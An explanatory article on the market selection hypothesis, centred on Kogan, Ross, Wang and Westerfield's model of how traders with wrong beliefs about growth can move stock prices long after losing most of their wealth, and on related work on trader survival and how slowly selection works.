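# Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield on the price impact and survival of irrational traders

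## Why were irrational traders expected to lose their influence on prices?

According to the market selection hypothesis, traders with less accurate beliefs lose their wealth to the market, and their beliefs therefore stop affecting prices. Economists usually trace the idea to Milton Friedman, and for about fifty years they treated losing wealth and losing influence as the same thing. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006), by Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield, presents a model of a stock market in which a trader whose share of wealth is shrinking to nothing can still move prices for a long time.

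### Friedman's argument

Friedman was writing about currencies in his essay "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates", which began as a memorandum he wrote in 1950 for a US government agency in Paris (Tavlas, *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969*, 2023). He published a revised version in 1953, when most economists favoured fixed rates. One common objection to floating rates was that speculators would make them swing. Friedman answered that calling speculation destabilising is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money" (quoted in Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets*, 2010).

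A speculator pushes a currency's price up when he buys and down when he sells, so to widen its swings he has to buy when it is already expensive and sell when it is already cheap. If he buys at 110 and sells at 90, he loses 20 on every unit, while a speculator who buys at 90 and sells at 110 narrows the swings and earns 20. Friedman suggested judging central banks' interventions as one would judge an ordinary speculator's, as the Reserve Bank of Australia paper *Reserve Bank Operations in the Foreign Exchange Market* recounts. Tavlas points out that Friedman offered no data for these arguments.

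Another essay in the same 1953 book makes a broader version of the argument, about firms. As quoted in Blume (2011), *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, it says that a business whose behaviour happens to maximise profits will prosper and expand, while one whose behaviour does not will lose resources, so "natural selection" justifies the economist in assuming that firms maximise profits. Paul Cootner stated the argument clearly for the stock market in 1964. He argued that traders who forecast better than average accumulate wealth, so their forecasts have a growing influence on the price, which moves closer to the true value. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, call the usual attribution to Friedman incorrect and credit Cootner and Eugene Fama with working out what selection implies for asset markets.

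The general argument is that traders with wrong beliefs lose their wealth to traders with better ones, and that traders without wealth do not affect prices. Cootner's version includes both claims, but the currency passage supports only the first, since it links destabilising trades to losses.

If traders with wrong beliefs move prices, prices are a poor guide to what assets are worth, and capital and risk are misallocated. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in a draft of *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, give market efficiency as the main reason for interest in whether such traders survive.

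Theorists also needed the conclusion for their models. Standard models of asset prices assume that every trader knows the true probabilities. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, though nobody thinks it describes every investor. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that a theory in which investors may believe anything puts no restriction on how prices move, because some set of beliefs will fit any price history. Selection offered a reason to keep the assumption, since prices would look as if everyone had known the truth once bad forecasters had traded for long enough. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, count this among the major arguments for rational expectations, and note that it may be of some comfort even in a market that new bad forecasters keep entering.

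### What "irrational" means here

The irrational trader in this literature maximises expected utility. He multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability he assigns to it, adds up the results, and chooses the portfolio with the highest total. He is irrational only because some of his probabilities are wrong. In the 2006 paper, he misjudges the economy's growth rate by a fixed amount and never corrects the error.

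Suppose next year brings either a boom or a bust, each with a true probability of 1/2, and a pessimist puts the bust at 3/4. He maximises

¼ u(boom) + ¾ u(bust),

where u is the utility of what he consumes in each case. The same sum can also take the form

½ × [½ u(boom)] + ½ × [1½ u(bust)].

The second line describes someone who knows the true probabilities but cares half as much about consumption in a boom and one and a half times as much in a bust, perhaps because he has to support out-of-work relatives in a bust. The two people make the same trades at any prices. In general, one can replace a wrong belief with the true one without changing the trades by multiplying utility in each state (each possible outcome) by the ratio of the wrong probability to the true one, which economists write as ξ.

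Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence raises a question about what irrationality is, but they set it aside. A man with relatives to support has made no mistake, yet he loses wealth at exactly the pessimist's rate. Economists can therefore use these models to test whether markets select for beliefs that match the true probabilities, but not whether they select for sensible or consistent choice, since every trader in the models chooses consistently. Economists who have studied consistency have found that it gives traders little protection. Blume and Easley report that traders who follow a rational portfolio rule can lose out to traders whose rules no rational person would adopt, even if both groups save at the same rate.

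### Prices and wealth in a two-state market

Suppose the economy produces 2 units of consumption in the boom and 1 unit in the bust. A state price is today's price of one unit of consumption delivered only if a particular outcome occurs. A bond that pays one unit in either case costs the sum of the two state prices, which we set to 1 for convenience.

Prices depend on traders' risk aversion. Relative risk aversion, γ, measures how strongly a trader dislikes proportional risks to his consumption. When γ = 1, the trader has logarithmic utility, and an extra unit of consumption is worth twice as much to him if he has half as much. If all traders have logarithmic utility and true beliefs, a unit in the bust costs twice as much as a unit in the boom, so the state prices are 2/3 for the bust and 1/3 for the boom. The state price density is each state's price divided by its probability. It is high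 where consumption is scarce, and here it is twice as high in the bust as in the boom. With γ = 3, it would be eight times as high.

Now give half of all wealth to the pessimist.

| | Boom | Bust |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total consumption | 2 | 1 |
| State price, everyone accurate | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| State price density, everyone accurate | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| State price, pessimist owns half | 0.23 | 0.77 |
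| State price density, pessimist owns half | 0.46 | 1.54 |

The pessimist bids up the price of consumption in the bust. A stock that pays out everything the economy produces would cost 1.33 without him (2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0.67) and costs 1.23 with him, about 8 percent less. His price impact is this difference between actual prices and those in a comparison economy without the irrational belief.

The pessimist gets 60 percent of total consumption in a bust and a third of it in a boom. The ratio of his consumption to the accurate trader's starts at one, rises by half in a bust and falls by half in a boom, so one of each leaves it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the market reopens every year and both traders are equally patient, then after ten booms and ten busts the ratio is 0.75 to the tenth power, or 0.056, and he has about 5 percent of total consumption. After twenty of each he has 0.3 percent. A lucky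 run of busts can make him rich for a while, but with probability one the ratio goes to zero in the long run. Economists call this extinction, and say that a trader who avoids it survives.

Blume and Easley analyze a version with constant total consumption, in which state prices are the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. They note that wealth moves between traders according to Bayes' rule, just as probability moves between rival hypotheses. Each trader corresponds to a hypothesis, and his share of wealth to its probability given the evidence so far.

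### The proof that inaccurate traders disappear

For some time it looked as if the result might depend on logarithmic utility, which makes the example easy. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, the wealth ends up with those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes. If nobody does so, the winners need not be the best forecasters. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He proved that among traders with the same discount factor, the weight they put on next year's utility relative to this year's, those who predict accurately prosper and drive the others out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to any allocation in which no consumer can gain without another losing. Competitive trade leads to such an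 allocation if markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell a claim on consumption in every possible outcome.

The core of the proof is short. Each trader buys claims on a given history of booms and busts until the marginal utility of consumption there (the value to him of one more unit), weighted by the probability that he gives that history, is in proportion to the claim's price. Both traders face the same price. For an accurate trader A and an inaccurate trader B with the same discount factor it follows that

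u′(c_A) / u′(c_B) = λξ,

where u′ is marginal utility, c_A and c_B are the two traders' consumption, λ is a constant that depends on their initial wealth, and ξ is now the likelihood of the whole history under B's belief divided by its true likelihood. In the example ξ halves with every boom and rises by half with every bust. Because booms and busts come equally often in the long run, it shrinks by about 13 percent a year on average and goes to zero.

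So the left-hand side must go to zero too, which requires either A's marginal utility to fall to zero or B's to grow without limit. Suppose total consumption can never exceed some ceiling. A's consumption then cannot exceed it either, so his marginal utility cannot fall below its value at the ceiling, which is positive. B's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which can happen only if his consumption goes to zero. If total consumption also never drops below some positive floor, B's share of it goes to zero as well.

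This argument holds however risk averse the traders are, which makes it the best defence of the claim that wrong beliefs cost traders their wealth. But it depends on the ceiling on the economy's size. Blume and Easley remark that their conclusions still hold if the ceiling rises slowly but may fail if it rises too quickly, and in most models of the stock market the economy grows without a ceiling.

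Patience can also outweigh accuracy. In Blume and Easley's setting, with independent draws and fixed beliefs, a trader's survival depends on the logarithm of his discount factor minus his error, measured as the relative entropy between the true probabilities and his own. A trader who puts the probability of the bust at 55 percent when the truth is 50 has an error of only 0.005. If his discount factor is 0.955 and his rival's is 0.95, his patience makes up for the error and the accurate trader disappears. The case where traders differ in patience and also learn is harder, and Massari's (2013) *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems about it. The earlier argument, which assumes equal patience and fixed beliefs, does not use that theorem.

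A trader's survival also depends on how accurate he is relative to the others. If all traders are equally patient and all are wrong, the least wrong ends up with all the wealth, and prices settle on his mistaken belief. The result can fail when markets are incomplete. In an example that Blume and Easley describe, over-optimistic traders bid an asset's price so high that accurate traders prefer to consume now and save little, which shrinks their wealth. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann raised a separate challenge in 1991, arguing that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market whose prices they did not influence.

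### From wealth to prices

All this work is about which traders keep their wealth. The claim that a trader without wealth has no effect on prices got far less attention. It seemed safe because, if prices average traders' beliefs weighted by wealth, a trader with no wealth has no weight in the average. In the example, when the pessimist's share of total consumption has fallen to 5 percent, the price of a claim on next year's output is less than 1 percent below its accurate level.

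Kogan and colleagues observed that the whole discussion of survival had tacitly assumed that traders who do not survive also lose their influence on prices. They later gave a separate proof that, in economies with a ceiling and a floor on consumption, inaccurate traders lose their impact on long-run state prices along with their consumption. Even with bounded consumption, however, prices can become efficient without skilled traders outlasting the rest. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found that this can happen in a market with a continuum of traders, where lucky traders with wrong beliefs may outlast skilled ones.

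Prices also average traders' beliefs by wealth in a special case, where utility is logarithmic and claims pay off next year. A stock that pays off decades from now gets part of its value from outcomes in which the economy is far smaller than it is today. Consumption is so scarce in those outcomes that a very small purchase can change the state price a lot, and a pessimist with almost no money left will spend it on those outcomes.

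## How can a trader with almost no wealth move prices?

A small purchase can change a price a great deal if it uses up most of what is on offer. Kogan and colleagues begin with an example in an economy with one day of trading and one later day of consumption. On the second day a single stock pays a dividend D, which is all there is to consume. D lies between 0 and 1 with probability density 2D, so low dividends are rare. The chance of a dividend below 0.01 is 1 in 10,000. A bond pays one unit whatever happens, and all prices are measured in bonds.

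The main trader has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs. When he is alone he consumes the whole dividend, so the state price density is proportional to his marginal utility, 1/D. Since the bond has to cost 1, the density must be 1/(2D), and the price of the stock is

∫₀¹ D × 1/(2D) × 2D dD = ½.

A second trader arrives and buys the bundle (1 − δ) min(δ, D) for a small δ. With δ = 0.01, he buys 99 percent of all consumption if the dividend is below 0.01, and 0.0099 units otherwise. The bundle costs him about 3 percent of the market's total wealth, and the stock price falls from 0.5 to about 0.248. With δ = 0.001, he needs 0.3 percent of total wealth, and the stock price is 0.249. As δ approaches zero, so does his wealth, and the stock price approaches a quarter of the bond's price, half of what it was without him.

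Most of the change comes from cases where the dividend, D, is very low. The second trader then leaves the main trader only a hundredth of the dividend, which makes the main trader's marginal utility a hundred times higher. A claim that pays one unit if D is below 0.01 used to cost 0.01 bonds and now costs 0.48. The bond also pays in that event, so almost half of its value now comes from an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The stock pays almost nothing in that event, so its value barely rises. The change can equally be described as the bond doubling in price while the stock keeps its value, so the size of the stock's fall depends on using the bond as the unit of account.

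### Why scarcity magnifies a small purchase

Let q be the price of one unit of consumption in some state, and C the main trader's consumption there. With logarithmic utility, q is proportional to 1/C. Someone who buys a small amount ε in that state pays qε for it. The main trader's consumption falls from C to C − ε, which raises q by about qε/C. Dividing the rise in price by the money spent gives

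(qε/C) / (qε) = 1/C.

A unit of wealth spent on a state therefore moves its price by 1/C. This ratio of price change to spending is 2 where the main trader consumes 0.5 and 200 where he consumes 0.005. The ratio is the same for the state price density if spending is measured per unit of the state's probability. For a trader with relative risk aversion γ, the ratio is γ/C.

Majumdar (2026) gives the same explanation in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* for why a trader can affect prices after her share of consumption has vanished.

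The example gives no one a reason to want the second trader's bundle. Kogan and colleagues call him a noise trader and assume his demand. To explain such demand, they need a model in which an ordinary wrong belief leads a trader to buy a similar bundle and keep buying it as he loses his money.

### The model

The model runs from date 0 to a final date T. Until then, the level of the dividend follows

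dD = D(μ dt + σ dB),

where μ is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility and B is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, which adds up all the surprises so far. The stock pays D once, at T, and the traders consume only then. There are two of them. They have the same risk aversion γ, each starts with half of the stock, and they can trade the stock and the bond at any moment without limits on borrowing. One trader knows the true growth rate μ. The other believes that it is μ + σ²η.

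Because there is only one source of risk, two securities are enough to make markets complete. By adjusting their holdings continually, the traders can put together a claim on any final level of the dividend. The rule from the extinction proofs then applies, and the likelihood ratio of the irrational trader's belief to the truth is

ξ_t = exp(−½η²σ²t + ησB_t).

With logarithmic utility and equal starting wealth, ξ_t is also the ratio of the irrational trader's wealth to the accurate trader's. The first term in the exponent steadily lowers this ratio, whether the irrational trader is an optimist or a pessimist, and the second term reflects his luck.

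At any given date, ξ is proportional to D raised to the power η. A pessimist with η = −2 therefore consumes four times as much relative to the accurate trader if the final dividend is half as large. His fixed mistake about growth is enough to leave him with nearly everything if the economy does badly enough and nearly nothing if it does well, which is close to the bundle in the one-period example.

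The price of the stock under logarithmic utility is

S/S* = (1 + ξ_t) / (1 + e^{−ησ²(T−t)} ξ_t),

where S* is the price without the irrational trader. The formula is easier to read upside down. Let α be the irrational trader's share of wealth, and S** the price if he owned everything, which is S* times e^{ησ²(T−t)}. Then

1/S = (1 − α)/S* + α/S**.

The price of a bond in shares of stock, 1/S, is the wealth-weighted average of the prices it would have if each trader were alone in the economy. The familiar idea that prices average beliefs by wealth is therefore still correct. But the two prices being averaged can be so far apart that a trader with a tenth of a percent of the wealth determines the result.

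### A pessimist after 150 years

In one illustration, Kogan and colleagues set growth at 5 percent a year, volatility (σ) at 15 percent, η at −2 and the horizon at 400 years. The pessimist's error about growth is σ²η, or −4.5 percentage points, so the pessimist expects growth of 0.5 percent a year.

Suppose 150 years have passed and the surprises have cancelled out, so that B is zero, its most likely value. Then ξ is e^{−6.75}, or 0.00117, and the pessimist has about 0.12 percent of all wealth. Over the remaining 250 years, a gap of 4.5 points in the growth rate compounds to a factor of about 77,000. If each trader had an economy to himself, a bond would cost 77,000 times as many shares in the pessimist's economy as in the accurate trader's. The weighted average is 0.9988 × 1 + 0.00117 × 77,000, or about 91, so the stock costs about 1/91 of S*, or 1.1 percent.

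The pessimist also raises the stock's Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return in excess of the bond's, divided by its volatility, from 0.15 to about 0.45. Volatility rises from 15 to about 45 percent because bad news now lowers the price in two ways. It reduces the dividend that traders can expect, and it makes the outcomes that the pessimist has bet on more likely, which increases his weight in the average.

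The accurate trader has 99.9 percent of the wealth and already owns practically all of the stock, so he would have to borrow to buy more and push up its low price. A trader with logarithmic utility invests a fraction of his wealth equal to the expected excess return divided by the square of the volatility. That fraction is 0.0225/0.0225 without the pessimist and about 0.20/0.20 with him. In both cases, the accurate trader wants to put all his wealth into the stock but doesn't want to borrow to buy more.

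About half of the bond's value at this point comes from cases in which the economy shrinks by more than 99.9 percent over the remaining 250 years. That is seven standard deviations below what the accurate trader expects. Its true probability is less than one in a trillion, but the pessimist puts it at a little under one in a hundred. An effect of this size therefore depends on assuming that the utility function and the bell curve of growth rates both hold for outcomes so far from the average that no data could confirm either.

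Cvitanić and Malamud (2010) prove in *Price Impact and Portfolio Impact* that a trader has a long-run effect on prices exactly when his share of final wealth keeps a non-negligible market value. Equivalently, he has to survive under the risk-neutral measure, which reweights the probabilities by state prices and so gives more weight to outcomes where consumption is expensive. In the example, a security that pays the pessimist's share of total wealth at the final date has an expected payoff of less than 0.0012 but a price of 0.99 bonds, because it pays in those outcomes. Cvitanić and Malamud take their result to mean that Friedman's intuition was correct after a small change. That reading is generous, since the reweighted probabilities already contain the pessimist's effect on state prices, and under the true probabilities he still loses his wealth but keeps his influence on prices.

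All these figures are for a path without net surprises, and the paper's formal guarantee is much weaker at these values. Proposition 3 in the 2004 draft says that at some date no earlier than T/(1 + |η|), the chance that the pessimist holds more than a fraction ε of wealth is at most ε, and so is the chance that the price is above ε times S*. But ε can be no smaller than

exp(−σ²η²T / (12(1 + |η|))),

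which is about 0.37 here. A 37 percent chance that he still has more than 37 percent of the wealth would not impress anyone. The guarantee becomes sharp only for much longer horizons.

Applying the price formula directly gives a better estimate. After 150 years, there is about a 61 percent chance that the pessimist has less than 1 percent of the wealth and the stock costs less than half of S*. In most of the remaining cases, he has been lucky and is still fairly rich. Kogan and colleagues say the accurate trader controls the wealth by then with a probability of almost one. This slightly overstates his position, because the pessimist has about a one in nine chance of still holding more than a tenth of the wealth.

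### How long the effect lasts

If the surprises go on cancelling out, the example develops as follows.

| Year | Pessimist's share of wealth | Stock price as a share of S* | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.012% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.0013% | 99% | 0.15 |

The pessimist's wealth shrinks steadily through the whole period, while the Sharpe ratio hardly moves for 150 years and then drops to its normal level within a century. The turning point is where the two terms in the average are equal, meaning that ξ_t e^{−ησ²(T−t)} is 1. For a pessimist on the path without surprises, the exponent of that product is

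|η|σ² [(T − t) − ½|η|t].

The first term in the brackets is the time left for the disagreement about growth to compound, and the second reflects the wealth he has already lost. They balance at t = 2T/(2 − η), which is year 200 in the example.

For any risk aversion from 1 upwards, Kogan and colleagues find that the effect lasts for a fraction

λ_S = 2/(2γ − η)

of the horizon and then fades (Proposition 5 in the 2004 draft). With η = −2, that is half of the horizon for γ = 1 and a quarter for γ = 3. A stronger pessimist has a shorter run, because he loses his wealth faster: with γ = 1 and η = −4, it is a third. Kogan and colleagues also mapped, in the 2003 version of the paper, who still affects the price two thirds of the way through. By the formula, a vanishing trader can do so only if 2γ − η is below 3, which for a pessimist means mild pessimism and a risk aversion under 1.5.

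Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield measure the duration of the price impact as a fraction of the economy's horizon, and they call the impact persistent only if it lengthens in proportion to the horizon. An impact that lasted fifty years however long the economy ran would be temporary. Even a persistent impact always ends before the horizon does. Cvitanić and Malamud note that with two traders it vanishes close enough to the final date, when there is no time left for the disagreement to compound.

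The numbers are less dramatic over a horizon closer to a human lifetime. Kogan and colleagues also look at a 50-year economy with an extreme pessimist, η = −4, who expects output to shrink by 4 percent a year. In year 25, he has about 1 percent of the wealth, and the stock is about 8.5 percent cheaper than it would be without him. The turning point comes earlier, in year 17. By year 25, his effect on state prices has disappeared for ordinary outcomes but is still large for the worst ones.

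### Which vanishing traders matter

According to Cvitanić and Malamud, when both traders have the same risk aversion, an irrational trader who does not survive can affect prices only if he is a pessimist. An extreme optimist also loses his wealth, but he spends what he has left on claims that pay off if the economy booms. Consumption is plentiful in those outcomes, so 1/C is small and his purchases barely change the state prices. In the long run, the stock price is therefore the same as it would be without him.

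The accurate trader can also be the one who loses almost all his share of wealth, because a moderate optimist can outlast him when γ is above 1. The accurate trader is more pessimistic than the optimist, so he holds the claims on bad outcomes and keeps the price below S** for the same fraction λ_S of the horizon. With γ = 3 and η = 2, that fraction is one half. Even with almost no wealth, he keeps the price closer to its accurate level than the optimist's belief would.

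In their 2009 paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues use a stricter definition of price impact. They attribute this impact to how much the traders' consumption shares fluctuate rather than to how large the shares are.

### No extreme positions

In this model, the pessimist bets on a collapse of the economy by holding less stock than other people. While his effect on the price lasts, the fraction of his wealth in the stock is close to 1/(1 − η), according to Proposition 7 in the 2004 draft. For η = −2, that means one third in stock and two thirds in bonds. He neither borrows nor sells short during this time. Because he keeps this mix for centuries, he loses far less than the accurate trader in a long decline. He sells the stock short, by an amount about equal to his wealth, only after the effect has faded, when the stock is back near S* and he considers it overpriced.

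Kogan and colleagues also prove a limit for both traders at all times. The position in the stock, as a multiple of the trader's wealth, never exceeds

1 + |η|(γ + 1)/γ

in either direction, which is 5 in the 400-year example. The solution therefore stays the same if a regulator or a broker limits positions, provided that the limit is no tighter than this. The really large positions in the model belong to the extreme optimist. With γ = 5 and η = 16 he holds stock worth 17 times his wealth for more than a quarter of the horizon, and he is the one trader whose effect on the price disappears.

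The pessimist's influence on prices makes him worse off, because his own demand makes the protection he wants more expensive. In the 2003 version, Kogan and colleagues estimate this loss for γ above 1 using the certain payment that would be as good as his risky consumption, judged by the true probabilities. With γ = 3, η = −2 and volatility of 15 percent, their formulas imply that this payment falls behind the accurate trader's by 2.5 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent if his trades did not affect prices.

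## Which traders survive, and how quickly do the others disappear?

The pessimist loses his money because he holds too little stock. A trader who makes the opposite mistake takes more risk than he realises, and risky assets usually earn more. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, studied noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary. If these traders underestimate the risk, they can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion. They can end up with most of the wealth with probability close to one, even though they consume more. The result assumes that they do not affect prices.

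In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) object that the argument misuses the law of large numbers. Each asset in the 1991 model has its own risk, which rational traders avoid and noise traders take on. That risk will probably ruin any given noise trader, but a lucky few get so rich that noise traders as a group seem to gain.

Blume and Easley make the point with bets on coins. Suppose every trader has his own coin, which lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a correct bet pays back twice the stake. With logarithmic utility, a trader who knows the odds puts 60 percent of his savings on heads and 40 percent on tails. An overconfident trader who believes the chance of heads is 90 percent puts 90 percent on heads and 10 percent on tails. His savings grow by 16 percent a round on average, compared with 4 percent for the accurate trader. But they shrink to a fifth whenever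 tails comes up, so over many rounds with about 60 percent heads, he loses about a quarter of his savings per round, while the accurate trader gains 2 percent.

After 100 rounds, most of the overconfident group's average wealth would belong to traders who had thrown at least 93 heads, and a trader's chance of doing that is less than one in a trillion. An infinite population always includes some traders that lucky, but any finite population eventually has none, and the group's share of wealth goes to zero.

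This objection concerns risks that differ from trader to trader. The 2006 model has one stock, whose return is the same for everyone, so a trader who takes too much risk can't grow richer than the others through individual luck and would have to do so another way.

### Risk and growth

If a trader keeps w times his wealth in the stock, his wealth grows in the long run at the rate

wm − ½w²σ²,

where m is the stock's expected return in excess of the bond's. The second term is the cost of volatility: a gain of 50 percent followed by a loss of 50 percent leaves 75 percent of the money.

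In an economy of accurate traders with γ = 5 and a volatility of 18 percent, the equilibrium m is γσ², or 16.2 percent. Each trader holds stock worth his entire wealth, which grows by 14.6 percent a year relative to the bond. The growth-optimal portfolio, the one with the highest long-run growth rate, holds stock worth five times wealth and grows by 40.5 percent a year relative to the bond. A trader who holds nine times his wealth in stock grows his wealth at the same rate as one who holds one times his wealth, and at ten times, wealth grows no faster than the bond.

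Anyone who holds between one and nine times their wealth in stock, for whatever reason, accumulates wealth faster than the accurate traders. The accurate traders grow more slowly because they dislike risk enough to give up growth for safety, not because they have made a mistake. With logarithmic utility, the growth-optimal position is one, which accurate traders already hold, so no error can make a trader's wealth grow faster than theirs.

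### The survival condition

The full model also has to account for the irrational trader's effect on prices. The rule from the extinction proofs gives the ratio of his final consumption to the accurate trader's as (bξ_T)^{1/γ}, where b is a constant that depends on initial wealth. When both start with half of the stock, Kogan and colleagues show that

b = e^{(γ−1)ησ²T}.

Putting in the formula for ξ_T turns the ratio into

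exp{ (ησ²T / 2γ) × [2(γ − 1) − η] + ησB_T / γ }.

The surprises B_T typically grow only with the square root of the horizon, so over a long enough horizon the first term determines who survives. It is negative for every pessimist, so he vanishes. For an optimist with η between 0 and 2(γ − 1), it is positive, so the accurate trader vanishes. If η is above 2(γ − 1), it is negative and the optimist vanishes. Both survive only if η is exactly 2(γ − 1). When γ = 1, no optimist survives.

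One of the paper's examples uses γ = 5, true growth of 12 percent, volatility of 18 percent and a horizon of 30 years, so the limit for η is 8. The table gives shares for the path on which the surprises cancel out.

| η | Growth he expects | His share of final consumption | Chance that he ends up with more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | 4% | 8% | 1 in 7 million |
| 4 | 25% | 83% | 98% |
| 16 | 64% | 0.0004% | 1 in 25,000 |

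The optimist in the middle row wins because his demand makes consumption in good outcomes expensive relative to consumption in bad ones. The accurate trader therefore buys more consumption in bad outcomes and gives up wealth in good ones, including the likely ones. With γ = 5, he prefers this trade even though it leaves him richer than the optimist only in the worst 2 percent of cases.

Kogan and colleagues call this optimist moderate, but he expects the economy to grow twice as fast as it does. After eight years of data, the standard error of the average growth rate would be about 6 percentage points, and his belief is 13 points off. He survives only because he never revises his belief in light of the data. The limit 2(γ − 1) corresponds to an error of 2(γ − 1)σ² in yearly growth, which is 26 points here. If volatility were 3 percent instead of 18, that error would be 0.7 points. Optimists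 therefore survive over a wide range of errors only in a very volatile economy or when traders are very risk-averse.

### Why fixed prices give the wrong answer

Kogan and colleagues also work out what would follow if prices were treated as fixed, as De Long and colleagues do. Suppose the optimist has become so poor that the stock behaves as if he were absent, and he picks the portfolio that would be best if the stock always behaved that way. He then holds 1 + η/γ times his wealth in stock. With γ = 5, that stays below nine as long as η is below 40, so he would survive even if he expected growth of 140 percent a year. In the full model, he survives only if η is below 8.

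The assumption about prices holds here, since a strong optimist who has lost his money no longer affects the stock price. But the shortcut gives the wrong portfolio. At η = 16 it puts his stock holding at 4.2 times his wealth, when he actually holds 17 times. The remaining 12.8 times his wealth is hedging demand, stock he buys to protect himself against changes in future returns.

He wants this protection because he expects a boom, though one is very unlikely. In a boom he would own most of the market, and the stock would be so expensive that, by his own beliefs, its Sharpe ratio would be 0.9 instead of 3.8. A trader with γ above 1 wants extra wealth when future returns are poor, and owning more stock beforehand would give him that wealth in a boom.

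With 17 times his wealth in stock, he loses about 85 percent of his money a year if there are no surprises. By the paper's formulas for long horizons, these losses continue for 29 percent of the horizon, or about eight and a half years out of 30, and leave him with a fifty-millionth of the accurate trader's wealth. After that, too little time remains for the boom to matter, so he drops the hedge and holds 4.2 times his wealth in stock. He then outgrows the accurate trader by about 25 percent a year, as the shortcut predicts, but this comes far too late for him to catch up, and he finishes with about 1/250,000 of the accurate trader's wealth.

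The shortcut also overstates the accurate trader's ability to survive. It predicts that he can recover from near ruin in a market full of optimists whenever η is above 4.4, so both traders survive when η is between 4.4 and 40. In the full model, he disappears for any η between 0 and 8.

### The role of the horizon

The moderate optimist's ξ shrinks, like that of any trader with a wrong belief, but he survives because b grows faster. With η = 4, each additional year of horizon multiplies ξ by about 0.77 on the path without surprises and multiplies b by 1.68.

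The constant b grows with the horizon T because both traders start with the same wealth whatever the horizon. With γ = 5, most of the value of final consumption lies in bad outcomes, where consumption is expensive. The accurate trader wants more consumption in those outcomes than the optimist does, so the same budget buys him less in ordinary outcomes, and this difference grows with the horizon. If b stayed fixed as T increased, ξ alone would determine which traders survive, and every trader with a wrong belief would vanish. But keeping b fixed would require the optimist to start with a smaller share of wealth the longer the horizon.

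The 2006 paper thus defines survival by comparing separate economies, each of which lasts longer than the one before and starts with an even split. In a single economy that goes on forever, where people consume as they go along, initial wealth fixes b once, and the answer changes.

### When traders consume along the way

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, analyzes an economy of this kind and finds that an investor survives only if he has the lowest survival index. Muraviev (2011), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, derives a more general index, which in the simple case comes down to

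ρ + γ(μ − ½σ²) + ½δ².

Here ρ is the rate at which the trader discounts future utility, and δ is his error about growth, divided by the volatility (ση in the 2006 model's notation). If everyone has the same patience and risk aversion, only the last term differs between traders, and the least accurate lose whether they are optimists or pessimists. The optimist with η = 4, who gets 83 percent of consumption after 30 years in the earlier model, would fall from half of consumption to 17 percent over the same period in this model.

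The reason is that beliefs also affect saving. An optimist may still pick a portfolio that grows faster than the accurate trader's, but he expects to be rich, and with γ above 1 this makes him spend more of his wealth now. Traders in the 2006 model cannot make this mistake because they consume only at the final date. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that wrong beliefs about saving can reduce a trader's chance of survival.

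### How slow selection is

Yan's calibrations led him to call the selection process "excessively slow". The index shows why. With equal preferences and no net surprises, the ratio of the less accurate trader's consumption to the accurate trader's falls as e^{−δ²t/2γ}. At a volatility of 18 percent, a trader who starts with half of all consumption would take this long to fall to 5 percent:

| Error in yearly growth | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
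|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,900 years | 9,500 years |
| 2 points | 480 years | 2,400 years |
| 5 points | 76 years | 380 years |
| 13 points | 11 years | 57 years |

A trader with half the error takes four times as long to disappear, and risk-averse traders lose more slowly because they bet less on their opinions. Because of luck, a trader who is wrong by one point still has a 39 percent chance, after a century, of being ahead of an accurate trader who started with the same wealth. Lower volatility makes inaccurate traders disappear faster, since the truth is easier to see and people bet more on it. At 3 percent volatility, the 9,500 years become about 260.

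These times apply when there is only one risk to misjudge. If an investor misjudges several independent risks, the squares of his errors add up, so ten errors of the same size ruin him ten times as fast as one. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) calibrate an economy with many assets in which an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of his wealth in about 25 years. Slow selection is therefore partly a result of modeling only one stock.

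Learning can slow the disappearance again. Blume and Easley consider traders who all learn the truth eventually, but some must estimate more parameters than others. Traders with more parameters to estimate still vanish, but their disadvantage grows only with the logarithm of time. With logarithmic utility and one extra parameter, a trader's relative consumption falls roughly as one over the square root of time, so each halving takes three times as long as all the time before it.

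### Small differences in preferences

Because accuracy gives a trader such a small advantage each year, other traits can easily outweigh it. At 12 percent growth and 18 percent volatility, a one-point error adds 0.0015 to the index. A trader with that error drives out an accurate one if he discounts the future at 1.8 percent a year and his rival at 2 percent. Lower risk aversion can also offset errors. An investor with γ = 4.6 who is wrong by five points a year outlasts an accurate investor with γ = 5. Yan concludes that even slight variation in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate the market.

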